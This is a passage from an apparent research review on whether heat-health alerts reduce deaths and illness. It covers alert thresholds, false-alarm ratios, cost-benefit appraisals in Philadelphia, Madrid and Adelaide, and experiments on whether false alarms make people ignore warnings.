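Alerts may still save lives despite the finding on deaths. The team could pair only 55% of alert days with equally hot days that had no alert, because the hottest alert days had no match. The heat index averaged 38.4 °C on the paired alert days and 41.1 °C on the unpaired ones. Deaths on the paired days were only 1.1% higher than on days at least 2.8 °C cooler. If alerts prevented a quarter of those extra deaths, total deaths would fall by about 0.3%, which is at the edge of the interval. The American result is therefore just compatible with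 the 25% found in Europe, and easily compatible with 15%.

This comparison favors the alerts, because the cooler days had an average heat index of 31 °C and probably included some heat deaths. If heat killed more people than the 1.1% implies, the interval would rule out a 25% reduction. The European figure also covers everything a plan does all summer, including making people generally more careful in the heat. Weinberger and colleagues point out that such awareness would also protect people on days without an alert, so their comparison would not show that benefit.

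Forecast errors do not make days with and without alerts identical. Forecasters have some discretion and may issue an alert because they expect a long heatwave or know of some other danger. *Heat and Cold Mortality* (Savazzi, Linsenmeier and Wenz, 2026) found that consecutive hot days are up to 45% more lethal than isolated ones. To allow for earlier heat, Weinberger and colleagues adjusted for the heat index on the two previous days, which made little difference. Forecasts are also hotter on alert days, and people who hear a hotter forecast take more care whether or not there is an alert, so some of any benefit on those days comes from the forecast. That makes it slightly more disappointing that US deaths did not fall.

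Studies using similar designs elsewhere have had mixed results. Heo, Nori-Sarma and colleagues (2019), in *The Use of a Quasi-Experimental Study on the Mortality Effect*, combined difference-in-differences with mismatches between alerts and measured temperatures in seven Korean cities. They found no fall in total deaths, though deaths from some causes fell in groups defined by education, employment or marital status. Linsenmeier, Savazzi and Wenz (2025), in *Are Heat Warnings Effective*, compared days with similar weather in the German states and found that heat raised death rates less when there was a warning.

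### More recorded heat stroke

In 2020, Japan introduced regional heat alerts, triggered when the forecast wet-bulb globe temperature, an index of temperature, humidity and sunshine, was above 33 °C. In *Killer Alerts*, Lusher and Ruberg (2023) used forecast errors to compare regions and days with similar heat, and found that alerts led to a large increase in heat-stroke cases. The 2024 version, *Unveiling the Unseen Illness*, estimates the increase at 17%.

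An alert might increase the number of recorded heat strokes because people who feel ill recognise the symptoms and call for help, or because doctors and ambulance crews look for them. It might also cause more heat strokes, for example if people change their plans and spend more time outdoors. Lusher and Ruberg studied internet searches, phone-location data and ambulance records, and in 2023 they thought that both better reporting and riskier behaviour could be involved. They ruled out a third possibility, that crews were relabelling other sudden illnesses as heat stroke. In later versions of the paper, they attribute the increase mainly to reporting. In the most recent version, they add that four times as many heat strokes came to light in low-income neighbourhoods as in high-income ones.

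Better reporting is the more likely explanation, but it is less certain than the 17% increase itself, since the two economists changed their view of the cause while the increase remained. The American data also fit this explanation, with more admissions for heat stroke and no more deaths. However, deaths are a weak test, because the paired alert days had about 138,000 deaths and only 2,052 admissions for heat stroke and similar causes. Even if riskier behaviour had caused all of the extra admissions, and many of those patients had died, total deaths would hardly have changed. The severity of the extra cases would be a better test, since most should be mild if alerts mainly improve reporting.

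Small differences in heat explain only part of the American increase. Alert days were 0.4 °C hotter on average than the days paired with them. Given how steeply these admissions rise with heat, that difference would account for about two of the nine percentage points. The estimated increase also barely changed when the team adjusted for the exact heat index.

Luque-García, Enaworu and colleagues (2026), in *Heat alerts and emergency department utilization*, found the same pattern among 443,106 adult emergency visits to two San Diego hospitals in the warm months of 2012–2023. At the same maximum temperature, heat-related visits were 22% higher under an advisory, the lower level of alert, and 36% higher under a warning. Among people aged 65 or older, visits for all causes were 13% higher under a warning. Some of these increases may be due to heat that the temperature adjustment missed, but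 the results changed little when the team added humidity or the previous three days' temperatures.

Alerts can increase the number of recorded heat strokes by getting more people treated, so a service that judges itself by that number could wrongly conclude that its alerts do harm. Total deaths are a safer measure, but detecting a change in them takes very large samples.

### Services, reach and timing

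In many American counties, an alert is little more than a message. In Montreal, alerts led health workers to phone or visit home-care patients every day, move vulnerable ones to air-conditioned shelters and keep cooled rooms open overnight in care institutions. These services probably explain part of the difference in results. New York's plan also uses alerts to trigger services. When the city lowered its alert threshold in 2008, heat-related hospital admissions among older people fell, according to a study that Weinberger and colleagues cite. In their own national data, admissions rose on alert days.

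The evidence on services is still indirect. No study compared places that issued the same alerts but provided different services, and the European scores showed no clear advantage for fuller plans. Kristie Ebi, a heat and health researcher at the University of Washington, says in Seltenrich's *Montreal's Strategy for Hot Days* (2016) that very few plans are designed so that evaluators can tell which parts work. The review *Lethal Heat and Humidity Events* suggests studying cases where only one part of a plan changes, such as the threshold.

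A plan's effect also depends on whom it reaches. In Montreal, the gap in hot-day deaths between the least and most educated neighbourhoods narrowed by 2.5 a day (0.7 to 4.3), and the gap between people over and under 65 narrowed by 2.4 (0.3 to 4.6). These results are statistically stronger than the citywide one, which suggests that most of the benefit went to the people the plan targeted. In the US, by contrast, Weinberger and colleagues suspect that alerts may not reach the older people most likely to die.

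Warnings also miss many dangerous days. *Global Warming and the Elderly* reports that 58% of heat deaths in Shanghai occurred on days without a warning, under a system with a single threshold of 35 °C. There, a perfect response to every warning could have prevented at most 42% of the deaths.

Lead time might explain some of the differences too, but these evaluations did not test it.

| Evaluation | Effect of lead time | Effect of false alarms |
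|---|---|---|
| Weinberger and colleagues, US counties | Not measured | Not measured separately |
| Benmarhnia and colleagues, Montreal | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hess and colleagues, Ahmedabad | Not measured | Not measured |
| Urban and colleagues, Europe | Not measured | Not measured |
| Linares and colleagues, Spain | Not measured | Not measured |
| Luque-García and colleagues, San Diego | Not measured | Measured, for 2012–2016 |

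The US county study depends on forecast errors, but its result is an average over correct alerts and false alarms. The false alarms are alert days that were cooler than the threshold.

### False alarms in San Diego

Luque-García and colleagues are the exception. For 2012–2016, when fixed temperature thresholds applied, they checked whether the maximum temperature had reached the threshold in each postcode on each day. The table gives their results for advisories, converted to the measures used for the invented warning service.

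| | Coast | Inland | Mountains | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1.6% | 1.8% | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Hit rate | 71% | 53% | 22% | 27% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.1% | 4.3% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| False-alarm ratio | 65% | 82% | 57% | 88% |

The coast had the highest hit rate, but two in three of its advisories were false. The mountains had the lowest hit rate but the lowest false-alarm ratio, because hot days were about four times as common there. These figures somewhat exaggerate the errors, because each advisory covers a whole climate zone and a cool postcode within a hot zone counts as a false alarm. On false-alarm days the maximum temperature still averaged 32 °C, compared with 26 °C on ordinary days without an advisory.

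Emergency visits did not differ consistently between correct alerts, false alarms and misses, although hot days with an alert should have had fewer visits than hot days without one if alerts kept people out of hospital. Visits among men were 11% lower on days with a correct advisory than on ordinary days, and visits among non-Hispanic patients were 29% higher on days with a false warning. With dozens of comparisons, a few such results are likely by chance. The second is especially doubtful because 86% of the visits in the study came from the coast, which had no warnings in the five years studied.

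The San Diego study measures what happened on the day of a false alarm, when many people may have taken unnecessary precautions, but not whether they ignored the next alert.

The team also did not compare early alerts with late ones, though the weather service typically issues them 12 to 48 hours ahead. That is enough time to send messages, but it may not be enough to visit isolated people, which took up to three days in Nepalgunj. The US archive records the timing of every alert, so researchers could compare similar hot days with 12 and 48 hours' notice. They would have to account for the type of heatwave, because large, slow-moving ones are easier to forecast and probably deadlier, which could make the alerts with the longest notice appear the least effective.

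## Threshold and cost studies: what alert levels trade off and what alerts cost

Four in five heat advisories in inland San Diego were false alarms. A warning service can cut that share by raising its alert threshold, but it will then miss more dangerous days. The number of false alarms it should accept depends on how many dangerous days the extra alerts from a lower threshold catch and on what an alert costs.

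### Montreal: thresholds from past deaths

Quebec's heat alerts use temperature thresholds that researchers derived from past deaths. Issa, Chebana and colleagues (2021), in *A heat-health watch and warning system with extended season and evolving thresholds*, gave each month from April to October its own thresholds. People cope worse with heat before they are used to it, and climate models project more hot spells in spring and autumn. The team used daily deaths from 1981 to 2015 in Greater Montreal, which has 4.3 million people, and worked in four steps:

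1. They fitted a smooth curve to the daily deaths to estimate how many to expect on each date, and expressed each day's excess as a percentage of that number.
2. They identified past heat disasters, or "episodes". These were days when the excess passed a cut-off and the maximum and minimum temperatures were both unusually high for the month. Peaks less than three days apart counted as one episode.
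3. They checked how long deaths stayed high after a hot day, and on that basis averaged the temperatures over two days, giving the current day at least as much weight as the day before.
4. They tried many combinations of weights and thresholds and kept the one that caught the most episodes with the fewest false alarms.

The service would warn when the averaged maximum and the averaged minimum both exceeded the month's thresholds.

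| Month | Maximum above | Minimum above | Excess deaths that define an episode | Past episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 23 °C | 12 °C | 10% | 1 |
| May | 27 °C | 13 °C | 30% | 1 |
| June | 32 °C | 20 °C | 50% | 1 |
| July | 32 °C | 21 °C | 40% | 4 |
| August | 31 °C | 19 °C | 40% | 1 |
| September | 28 °C | 19 °C | 30% | 2 |
| October | 25 °C | 13 °C | 10% | 1 |

These thresholds caught all 11 episodes, with about 0.1 false alarms a year, or three or four in 35 years. The existing system, which uses 33 °C and 20 °C from May to September, also has a hit rate of 100%, with 0.12 false alarms a year.

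Montreal's method aims at a much rarer event than San Diego's, so San Diego's much worse record is not directly comparable. In Montreal, a July day with 20% more deaths than normal does not count as an episode, so an alert on that day would be a false alarm. The method has few false alarms because it would have issued only 14 or 15 alerts in 35 years, and it gives no warning on more ordinary hot days, when many people also die.

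### How far to trust a threshold fitted to 11 disasters

The hit rate of 100% was almost guaranteed, because the team tested the thresholds on the same episodes they used to choose them. Five of the seven months have a single episode, and thresholds just below that episode's temperatures will always catch it. The method chooses two thresholds and two weights for each month, so it fits 28 numbers to 11 episodes. Even if the team had fixed the thresholds beforehand, catching all 11 would be consistent with a true hit rate as low as 72%.

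A fairer test would leave out one episode, refit the thresholds and check whether they detect it. This is possible in July and barely possible in September, but in the other months it would leave no episodes to fit. The July 2018 heatwave, which raised deaths in the region by 30% over six days, would have been a natural test because it came after the data ended, but the paper does not apply the thresholds to it.

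Some of the episodes may also have had little to do with heat. In April the daily excess has a standard deviation of about 12%, so a day with 10% more deaths than expected is ordinary. Issa and colleagues chose the cut-offs from a graph, which they accept is subjective, and say the right ones for April and October are not obvious. I would therefore trust the July thresholds most and treat those for April and October as provisional.

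The team also used measured temperatures, while a real alert depends on a forecast. Three days ahead, even the corrected forecasts for Stockholm missed about half of the risk days. Thresholds also go out of date. Linares, Luna and colleagues, in *Finding the Right Thresholds to Trigger Action*, recalculated Madrid's trigger temperature using deaths from 2001–2009 to compare it with the one for 1986–1997.

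### Four methods, little agreement

Hajat, Sheridan and colleagues (2010), in *Heat-health warning systems*, applied four common ways of setting a trigger to the same data for Chicago, London, Madrid and Montreal:

- Air-mass classification sorts days by temperature, humidity, cloud, pressure and wind, and warns of the types of day on which deaths have risen in the past. Philadelphia uses it.
- Temperature–mortality analysis looks for the temperature above which deaths rise, as in Montreal.
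- A temperature–humidity index measures how hot the air feels.
- Physiological classification estimates the strain that the weather puts on the body.

The four methods identified largely different days as the most dangerous. The days that the temperature–mortality analysis identified generally had the highest excess deaths, which is a good reason to fit thresholds to local death data where there is enough of it.

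This disagreement makes it hard to compare false-alarm ratios between services, because a false alarm under one definition can be a hit under another. According to *A Systematic Review of Heat Health Warning Systems*, Hong Kong's warnings use an index of temperature, humidity and wind, while South Korea's use the daily maximum temperature. Pereira Marghidan (2025), in *Untangling the fragmented landscape*, traces such differences to the incompatible definitions and thresholds developed by health, weather and climate researchers.

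### Detroit: fewer false alarms or fewer misses

The choice of forecast matters as well as the choice of threshold. *Using Forecast and Observed Weather Data to Assess Performance of Forecast Products* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) compared the four forecasts available to Detroit in the summers of 2002–2006. It defined a heatwave as two or more consecutive days with a mean apparent temperature in the top 5% for that summer, which gave 14 heatwave days. Three forecasts came from weather models with a statistical correction. Local forecasters wrote the fourth, using the models and their own judgement.

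| Forecast one day ahead | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local forecasters | 8 | 6 | 5 | 38% |
| Global model | 8 | 6 | 9 | 53% |
| Regional model | 10 | 4 | 11 | 52% |
| Older regional model | 10 | 4 | 12 | 55% |

The local forecast had about half as many false alarms as the others, and the team considers it the best basis for alerts because people distrust a service that warns too often. By the cost-loss rule, it is the best choice only for some users. Following the regional model instead would have meant acting on eight more days and catching two more heatwave days, which is worthwhile if a day of protection costs less than a quarter of the loss it prevents. A health service with a cost-loss ratio below one quarter should therefore have preferred the regional model, even with about twice as many false alarms.

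The local forecast also weakened quickly with lead time. Two days ahead it had 11 false alarms, and three days ahead it missed 11 of the 14 heatwave days. Strangely, the global model did better three days ahead (11 hits and 5 false alarms) than one day ahead. The 14 days came from at most seven heatwaves, so much of this ranking may be luck.

### England: likelihood and impact together

England's alert colours combine the severity of the impact with its probability, so yellow can mean either near-certain mild effects or a small chance of severe ones. According to UKHSA's *Heat-Health Alerting system*, amber means the whole health service will probably feel the effects, and red means a significant risk to life even for healthy people.

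Setting alert colours by combining impact and probability is a rough version of the cost-loss rule. A 90% chance of two deaths and a 10% chance of 18 deaths both average 1.8 deaths, so a measure that prevents a third of the deaths is worth the same in both cases. It therefore makes sense to give them the same colour.

The two situations still call for different preparations, and people who see only the colour cannot tell which one applies. Near-certain mild heat is a reason to visit frail people today, while a small chance of severe heat is a reason to put ambulance crews on standby, which a manager can cancel tomorrow.

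Such alerts are also harder to score. If UKHSA issues ten yellow alerts for 10% chances of severe heat, about nine should pass without it, and a manager who counts those nine as false alarms will think the service is bad. An evaluator would have to check whether severe heat occurred about as often as the stated likelihoods implied.

### Philadelphia: 117 lives for $210,000

To find real cost-loss ratios, we need to know what alerts cost and what they save. *Evaluating the socioeconomic benefits of heat-health warning systems* found only four economic appraisals, one each for Philadelphia, Madrid and Adelaide, and one comparing London, Madrid and Prague.

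Teisberg, Ebi and colleagues, in *Heat Watch/Warning Systems Save Lives*, studied the days in the summers of 1995–1998 when Philadelphia had one of two dangerous types of air mass, plus the three days after each spell. Among people aged 65 or older, there were 2.6 fewer deaths a day during a warning and the three days after it than on the other days studied. Warnings and the three days after them covered 45 days, which gives an estimated 117 lives saved.

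The team valued each life at $4 million. Such figures come from what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, scaled up to one death. At that value, the benefit was $468 million, against a cost of $210,000 for 21 days with warnings.

The estimate of lives saved is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about six lives saved a day to one extra death. *Effectiveness of National Weather Service heat alerts in preventing mortality* gives the estimate some support, having found a lower death rate on the city's alert days. The cost estimate is largely an assumption. The team could price only a telephone helpline and extra ambulance crews, at $5,000 to $7,000 a day, and rounded the total up to $10,000. They treated the work of volunteers and of city employees on normal duties as free.

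In Philadelphia, forecasters issued a warning on only 16 of the 70 days when the warning system recommended one, and on five days when it did not. Some worried that false alarms would make the public stop responding. The 54 days when forecasters did not follow the recommendation were only about 0.4 °C cooler on average than the days with a warning. If a warning on each of those 54 days would also have saved 2.6 lives, issuing them would have saved about 140 lives at a cost of $540,000.

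Taken at face value, though, these figures would justify running the measures every summer day without waiting for a forecast, because a benefit more than 2,000 times the cost implies a cost-loss ratio of about 0.0004. Running the helpline and the extra crews on all 139 days of each summer would have cost about $5.6 million over the four years, less than the value of two lives. A city that declines to do so must think either that an alert really costs far more than $10,000 a day or that the measures work because they are used only rarely.

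### Madrid: from 12 to 3,700

The Madrid appraisal covers 2020–2040 and assumes an alert on every day above 34 °C, the temperature at which deaths in the city start to rise. It finds benefits 12 to 3,700 times the costs, and most of that range comes from how the team valued a death.

Some people who die in a heatwave would have died within weeks anyway. The appraisal assumes that these people make up between 35% and 75% of heat deaths and lose 16 days of life on average, while the others lose between several months and about 4.7 years. The central estimate of the benefit-cost ratio is 1,350 if every death counts at the full value of a life, and 42 if only the years of life lost count. Neither choice is simply correct, since the second gives almost no weight to the last weeks of a frail person's life. The benefits exceed the costs in Madrid either way, but by the same method the team would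 expect a lower bound below 1 for London, at which the costs would exceed the benefits.

The estimates also assume that the plan prevents 60–78% of heat deaths, a range from a French study of the 2006 heatwave. Urban and colleagues found 15% across Europe, excluding 2003. With 15%, the lowest ratio for Madrid falls from 12 to 3.

The cost estimate for Madrid is Philadelphia's, adjusted for income and population. Pavanello and Valenti used a similar method for Italy, taking $0.014 per resident per day from the Philadelphia figures and applying it to 124 days a year. This gives a cost of $102 million a year, compared with benefits of $1.75 billion, though they warn that costs may not scale in this way. All three appraisals therefore rest on one assumed cost of $10,000 a day.

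### Adelaide: less illness, no fewer deaths

The Adelaide team instead asked staff at nine agencies what they did and what it cost. A summer with one seven-day activation cost 593,000 Australian dollars (A$). This covered public warnings, a phone service for isolated people, welfare checks on mental health patients and extra shelter for homeless people. The total is about 53,000 euros per day of activation, nearly six times the figure for Philadelphia, based on the euro conversions in *Evaluating the socioeconomic benefits of heat-health warning systems*.

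An earlier study had compared a heatwave in 2009, before the system existed, with one in 2014. It credited the system with 297 fewer ambulance call-outs, 260 fewer hospital admissions and 279 fewer emergency visits, but found no fall in deaths. At standard prices, the savings over the nine-day activation in 2014 come to A$1.5 million to A$2.5 million, or 2.0 to 3.3 times the cost.

This is the most cautious of the appraisals because it puts no price on a life. It still has the weakness of any comparison with a disaster year, because the system was created in response to the extreme heatwave of 2009. Some of the savings are also not real reductions in spending, since a hospital pays for most of its beds and staff whether or not a patient arrives.

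### How many false alarms an alert can afford

The Adelaide figures are detailed enough to work out a tolerable false-alarm ratio. About A$357,000 of the cost goes on work that happens every summer with or without an alert, such as assessing patients' risk, training staff and monitoring computer systems. Activation costs about A$232,000 for seven days, or A$33,000 a day, so a nine-day alert costs about A$298,000.

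If a false alarm costs as much as a correct alert and saves nothing, one correct alert saves enough to pay for about five alerts at the low estimate and eight at the high one. Alerts therefore save more than they cost as long as the false-alarm ratio stays below about 80% and 88%, respectively. If there is one real heatwave a year and the savings must also cover the yearly preparations, these limits fall to 74% and 86%.

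By that standard, San Diego's coastal advisories, with a false-alarm ratio of 65%, would be worth their cost, but its desert advisories, at 88%, would not. The comparison is loose because a San Diego advisory triggers different services.

A service that cancels false alarms quickly can afford more of them. A false alarm cancelled after two days would cost about A$66,000, and even the low estimate would cover 12 of them for every real heatwave. But if the system had achieved only half of the low estimate, the limit for nine-day false alarms would fall to 24%.

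The table sets the appraisals side by side. The tolerable ratio is 100% minus the cost-loss ratio.

| Appraisal | Benefit per unit of cost | Cost-loss ratio | Highest false-alarm ratio at which alerts pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | About 2,200 | 0.04% | Over 99.9% |
| Madrid, every death at full value | 1,350 | 0.07% | 99.9% |
| Madrid, years of life lost | 42 | 2.4% | 98% |
| Madrid, lowest estimate | 12 | 8% | 92% |
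| Adelaide, activation costs only | 5.0 to 8.4 | 12% to 20% | 80% to 88% |
| Adelaide, all costs | 2.0 to 3.3 | 30% to 51% | 49% to 70% |

The estimates differ mostly because some appraisals count deaths and others do not. If a correct alert saves even one life, valued at the $4 million used for Philadelphia, the benefit covers 400 days of warnings at $10,000 a day. On cost grounds, the false-alarm ratio therefore hardly matters to a planner who believes that alerts save lives, but it matters a great deal to one who accepts only the evidence on illness.

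Rarity also matters, because the yearly preparations cost the same in a cool summer as in a hot one. If Adelaide had a severe heatwave only once in five years, the preparations would cost about A$1.8 million per heatwave. At the low estimate of savings, the system would then lose money even with no false alarms.

*Evaluating the cost-effectiveness of heat early warning systems* (Kosatsky, 2018) uses the example of Vancouver, which had 130 excess deaths in a hot spell in 2009. Kosatsky asks which combination of warnings, cooling rooms and greener streets would prevent half of those deaths most cheaply. Where extreme heat is rare, measures that also help on ordinary warm days have an advantage.

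### Costs that the appraisals leave out

Kosatsky lists the social and economic cost of false alarms among the things an appraisal should include. The appraisals for Philadelphia, Madrid, Adelaide and Italy leave it out, along with lost work, closed schools, cancelled operations and staff fatigue. Pavanello and Valenti acknowledge that people may stay away from work or use more energy after a warning. The Adelaide team notes that alerts may draw staff away from other services. It excluded changes to work and rest hours, which it regards as ordinary workplace safety. None of the four appraisals in the review includes the cost of the satellites and other forecasting equipment, on the assumption that this equipment already exists.

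Lost work could easily be the largest of these. If an alert in Adelaide led 2,000 outdoor workers to lose a day's pay of A$250 each, the loss would be A$500,000 a day, 15 times what the agencies spend on the activation. Over nine days it would exceed the whole saving in hospital and ambulance costs, even if the alert was correct.

The appraisals also leave out some benefits. The Adelaide appraisal doesn't count avoided visits to family doctors, and none of the appraisals counts the illness that workers avoid by stopping work early.

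Staff fatigue is harder to price because it builds up. A second false alarm in the same month probably costs more than the first, because managers have already used up overtime and goodwill, but the appraisals assign the same cost to every alert day. Hospitals could estimate the difference from their own records of overtime, sick leave and postponed operations during past alerts.

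## Experiments and surveys: whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

The appraisals of heat alerts count the cost of a false alarm only on the day it happens. They underestimate that cost if a false alarm also makes people less willing to act on the next warning, as Roulston and Smith's formula assumes. Experiments and surveys can test this assumption.

### The "cry wolf" effect and the case that it is a myth

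The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz set out the standard version of this idea in a 1984 book on false alarms. Mackie (2011), in *Crying Wolf*, quotes its central claim, that a new episode "is automatically altered by past experience". Ignoring warnings after false alarms can be rational. Someone who has heard ten heat warnings and seen two hot days has learnt that a warning means roughly a 20% chance of heat. By the cost-loss rule, that person is right to ignore warnings if protection costs more than a fifth of the loss. Studies of other alarms also suggest that false alarms weaken people's responses. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reviews experiments in which people reacted more slowly to alarms that were more often false, and drivers complied more with in-car warning systems that raised fewer false alarms.

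The evidence against the idea that false alarms make people ignore warnings comes mostly from how people behave in real emergencies. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, note that much of the research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no harm from false alarms. Field data cited by LeClerc show that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane will evacuate again. The risk-communication specialist Peter Sandman's explanation is that people understand that weather warnings, like smoke alarms, err on the side of caution, and would much rather have a false alarm than a disaster without warning.

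Mackie, who studied warning fatigue in Australia and New Zealand, found that writers on the subject were inconsistent. One called the effect a myth but argued only that false alarms do not always weaken warnings, which implies that they sometimes do. Sandman later wrote that false alarms about flu pandemics were a serious problem. Researchers also had no agreed way to measure warning fatigue, so the two sides could not settle the matter.

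Believing that false alarms make people ignore warnings can itself do harm. In a later talk, *'Deaf Ears'*, Mackie (2016) warned that officials who fear tiring the public may delay a warning or play down the danger. Some of Philadelphia's forecasters had this worry and often held back warnings that their system recommended.

### Salting roads in the laboratory

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether false alarms make people ignore warnings, using students at the University of Washington. According to LeClerc's dissertation, which gives the details, each student managed road maintenance for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and a freezing night without salt cost $5,000, so the cost-loss ratio was 0.2. Students could win a few real dollars by managing the budget well.

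A computer advised salting whenever the probability of frost reached a threshold, which differed between groups. Everyone saw the same 60 nights, 18 of which froze. Half the groups also saw the probability. The analysis covers 354 students, including a control group that received only a temperature forecast.

The compliance score in the table compares how often students did what the computer advised with how often the control group made the same choices without advice. A score of 1 means the advice had no effect.

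| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False-alarm ratio | Hit rate | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 100% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 89% | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 67% | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 39% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Students who received the most false alarms followed the advice less than those in the 20% and 30% groups. Compliance differed by about half a standard deviation between the 10% and 20% thresholds. The two psychologists called this the first controlled evidence they knew of for a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions and rated the effect as moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

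Part of this is good judgement. With a 10% threshold, the computer recommended salt nearly every night, including 11 when the chance of frost was too low to justify the expense. A student who learnt to ignore some of that advice was making better decisions, which is different from growing tired of warnings.

The comparison between the 20% and 30% groups is more useful to a warning service, because Roulston and Smith proposed raising the threshold as the remedy. Among students who received only advice, raising it from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or decision quality. At 40%, compliance disappeared, although trust remained about as high as at 30%. LeClerc suggests that misses were the reason, since the computer gave no advice to salt on 11 of the 18 freezing nights. The formula does not account for misses, so it predicts that compliance will keep rising with the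 threshold, which did not happen here.

The false-alarm ratios in this experiment ranged only from 53% to 68%, so the results cannot show what happens at 20%, or at 88%, the ratio for heat advisories in San Diego's desert. In an earlier version of the task, where almost 60% of the advice to salt was false, students followed the computer for only three nights on average before giving up on it. Much of the drop in compliance may therefore happen early, at ratios that many heat services would consider normal.

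### Advice or a probability

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, used a more abstract game. In each of 100 rounds, a player either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. The chance of the loss varied by round and averaged 50%. The cost was 25 tokens for half of the 240 students and 75 for the other half. Without a forecast, the first group did best by always paying and the second by always taking the risk. Some players saw the probability for each round, some saw only advice ("take the cost" or "take the risk"), some saw both and some saw neither. The students earned about $17 on average.

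The table shows how often players chose the action that was best on average.

| Best action in that round | No forecast | Probability | Advice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 75: take the risk (the usual choice) | 77% | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| Cost 75: pay (the exception) | 22% | 88% | 62% | 82% |
| Cost 25: pay (the usual choice) | 70% | 78% | 87% | 83% |
| Cost 25: take the risk (the exception) | 28% | 94% | 68% | 91% |

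Simple advice worked best when it matched what players would have done anyway. When it asked them to depart from their habit, they followed it less than 70% of the time, whereas about nine in ten did so when given a probability. A heat warning also asks people to depart from habit, because most people do nothing special on most days.

Players also became less willing to depart from their habit as wrong forecasts accumulated. Bolton and Katok estimate that each earlier wrong forecast reduced the odds of departing from it by about 5% when players could see probabilities and by about 9% when they had only advice.

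This is weaker evidence about false alarms than it seems, because the count of wrong forecasts includes misses. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, about nine in ten of the wrong forecasts in the 75-token game were misses, and only about one warning in eight was false. Players in that game still followed just 62% of the warnings that came without a probability. The result more likely reflects a general loss of trust in the forecasts, with errors of either kind sending people back to their habits. In heat, the habit is to do nothing, so misses could also weaken the response to the next warning.

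### Nine seasons of exaggerated forecasts

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, recruited 2,000 UK residents online, a broader group than students. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if the season was extreme. They saw the probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or more. They then stated the most they would pay for full protection.

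For the first nine seasons, a third of the participants received accurate forecasts. Another third received forecasts that often exaggerated the risk, and 58% of their warnings were false, compared with 25% in the accurate group. The rest received forecasts that often understated the risk. In the tenth season, everyone received an accurate forecast.

| Forecasts in seasons 1 to 9 | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
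|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Prone to false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Prone to misses | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms lowered the offer after a warning by 8%, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The team classes this as a small effect, and the probability stated in the tenth season influenced offers more. But the effect lasted, since false alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as those in the last three.

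The effect is surprisingly small given how bad the forecasts were. In the group prone to false alarms, an extreme season followed only about 42% of warnings. Someone who relied only on that record, and neither avoided nor sought risk, would have paid about 210 points for protection, but participants offered 305. Nine seasons is a short record, and people who dislike risk will pay more, but these participants seem to have trusted the warnings more than they should have.

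The result also gives a rough value for λ, the exponent for intolerance of false alarms in Roulston and Smith's formula. If compliance fell by the same 8% while the chance of the event after a warning fell from 75% to 42%, λ would be about 0.14, close to the value in their example of mildly intolerant people.

In an experiment reported in *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025), farmers similarly revised their beliefs about a forecast's accuracy after false alarms.

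### Does stating a probability repair trust?

Showing people the probability reduces the cry-wolf effect but does not remove it. In the road-salting experiment, adding the probability to the advice at the 20% threshold raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and closed about 45% of the gap between students' decisions and the best possible ones. Trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a scale of 1 to 6, which is still below the midpoint, and the difference could be due to chance. Raising the threshold improved none of these measures. Bolton and Katok also found a smaller cry-wolf effect when players could see probabilities. In a second study, with 118 students, explaining how the computer worked out its advice also reduced the effect, though by less.

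The British experiment leaves the question open because all of its participants saw probabilities. It shows that false alarms can reduce the response to warnings that include a probability. The probabilities stated in that group were too high, however, so a service with reliable forecasts should lose less trust.

Stating a probability could even reduce protection against rare heat. In LeClerc's earlier road-salting experiments, salting was worth its cost when the chance of frost was around 20%. On those nights, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a forecast temperature, presumably because 20% sounds low. A care home with a cost-loss ratio of 5% faces the same problem, because a 10% chance of dangerous heat is twice the level at which it should act but sounds reassuring.

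LeClerc proposes expressing such a risk relative to normal. If 38 °C occurs on 0.5% of summer days, a 10% chance makes it 20 times as likely as usual. In medicine, such statements have led people to take more precautions, sometimes more than they needed. Combining the probability with plain advice is probably safer, as in "there is a 10% chance of dangerous heat on Friday, which is enough to bring in extra staff". In Bolton and Katok's game, players given both did about as well as players given the better of the two alone, in every row of the table.

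### Tornado warnings

The best field evidence comes from tornadoes, because the US National Weather Service checks whether each warning came true. About three in four are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, with other factors held constant. The result held across several definitions of the areas and several periods.

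This is the strongest evidence that false alarms kill, since it is based on real casualties. But it includes no data on what people did, so it cannot show that they ignored the warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the model does not account for, such as how hard their storms are to see.

Trainor and colleagues phoned 804 households after 17 severe-weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks, and asked what people had done. In counties with higher false-alarm ratios, fewer people had taken protective action, in line with the casualty study. But people had little idea of the ratio. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings were false in most areas. After adjustment for other factors, the true ratio did not predict people's ratings.

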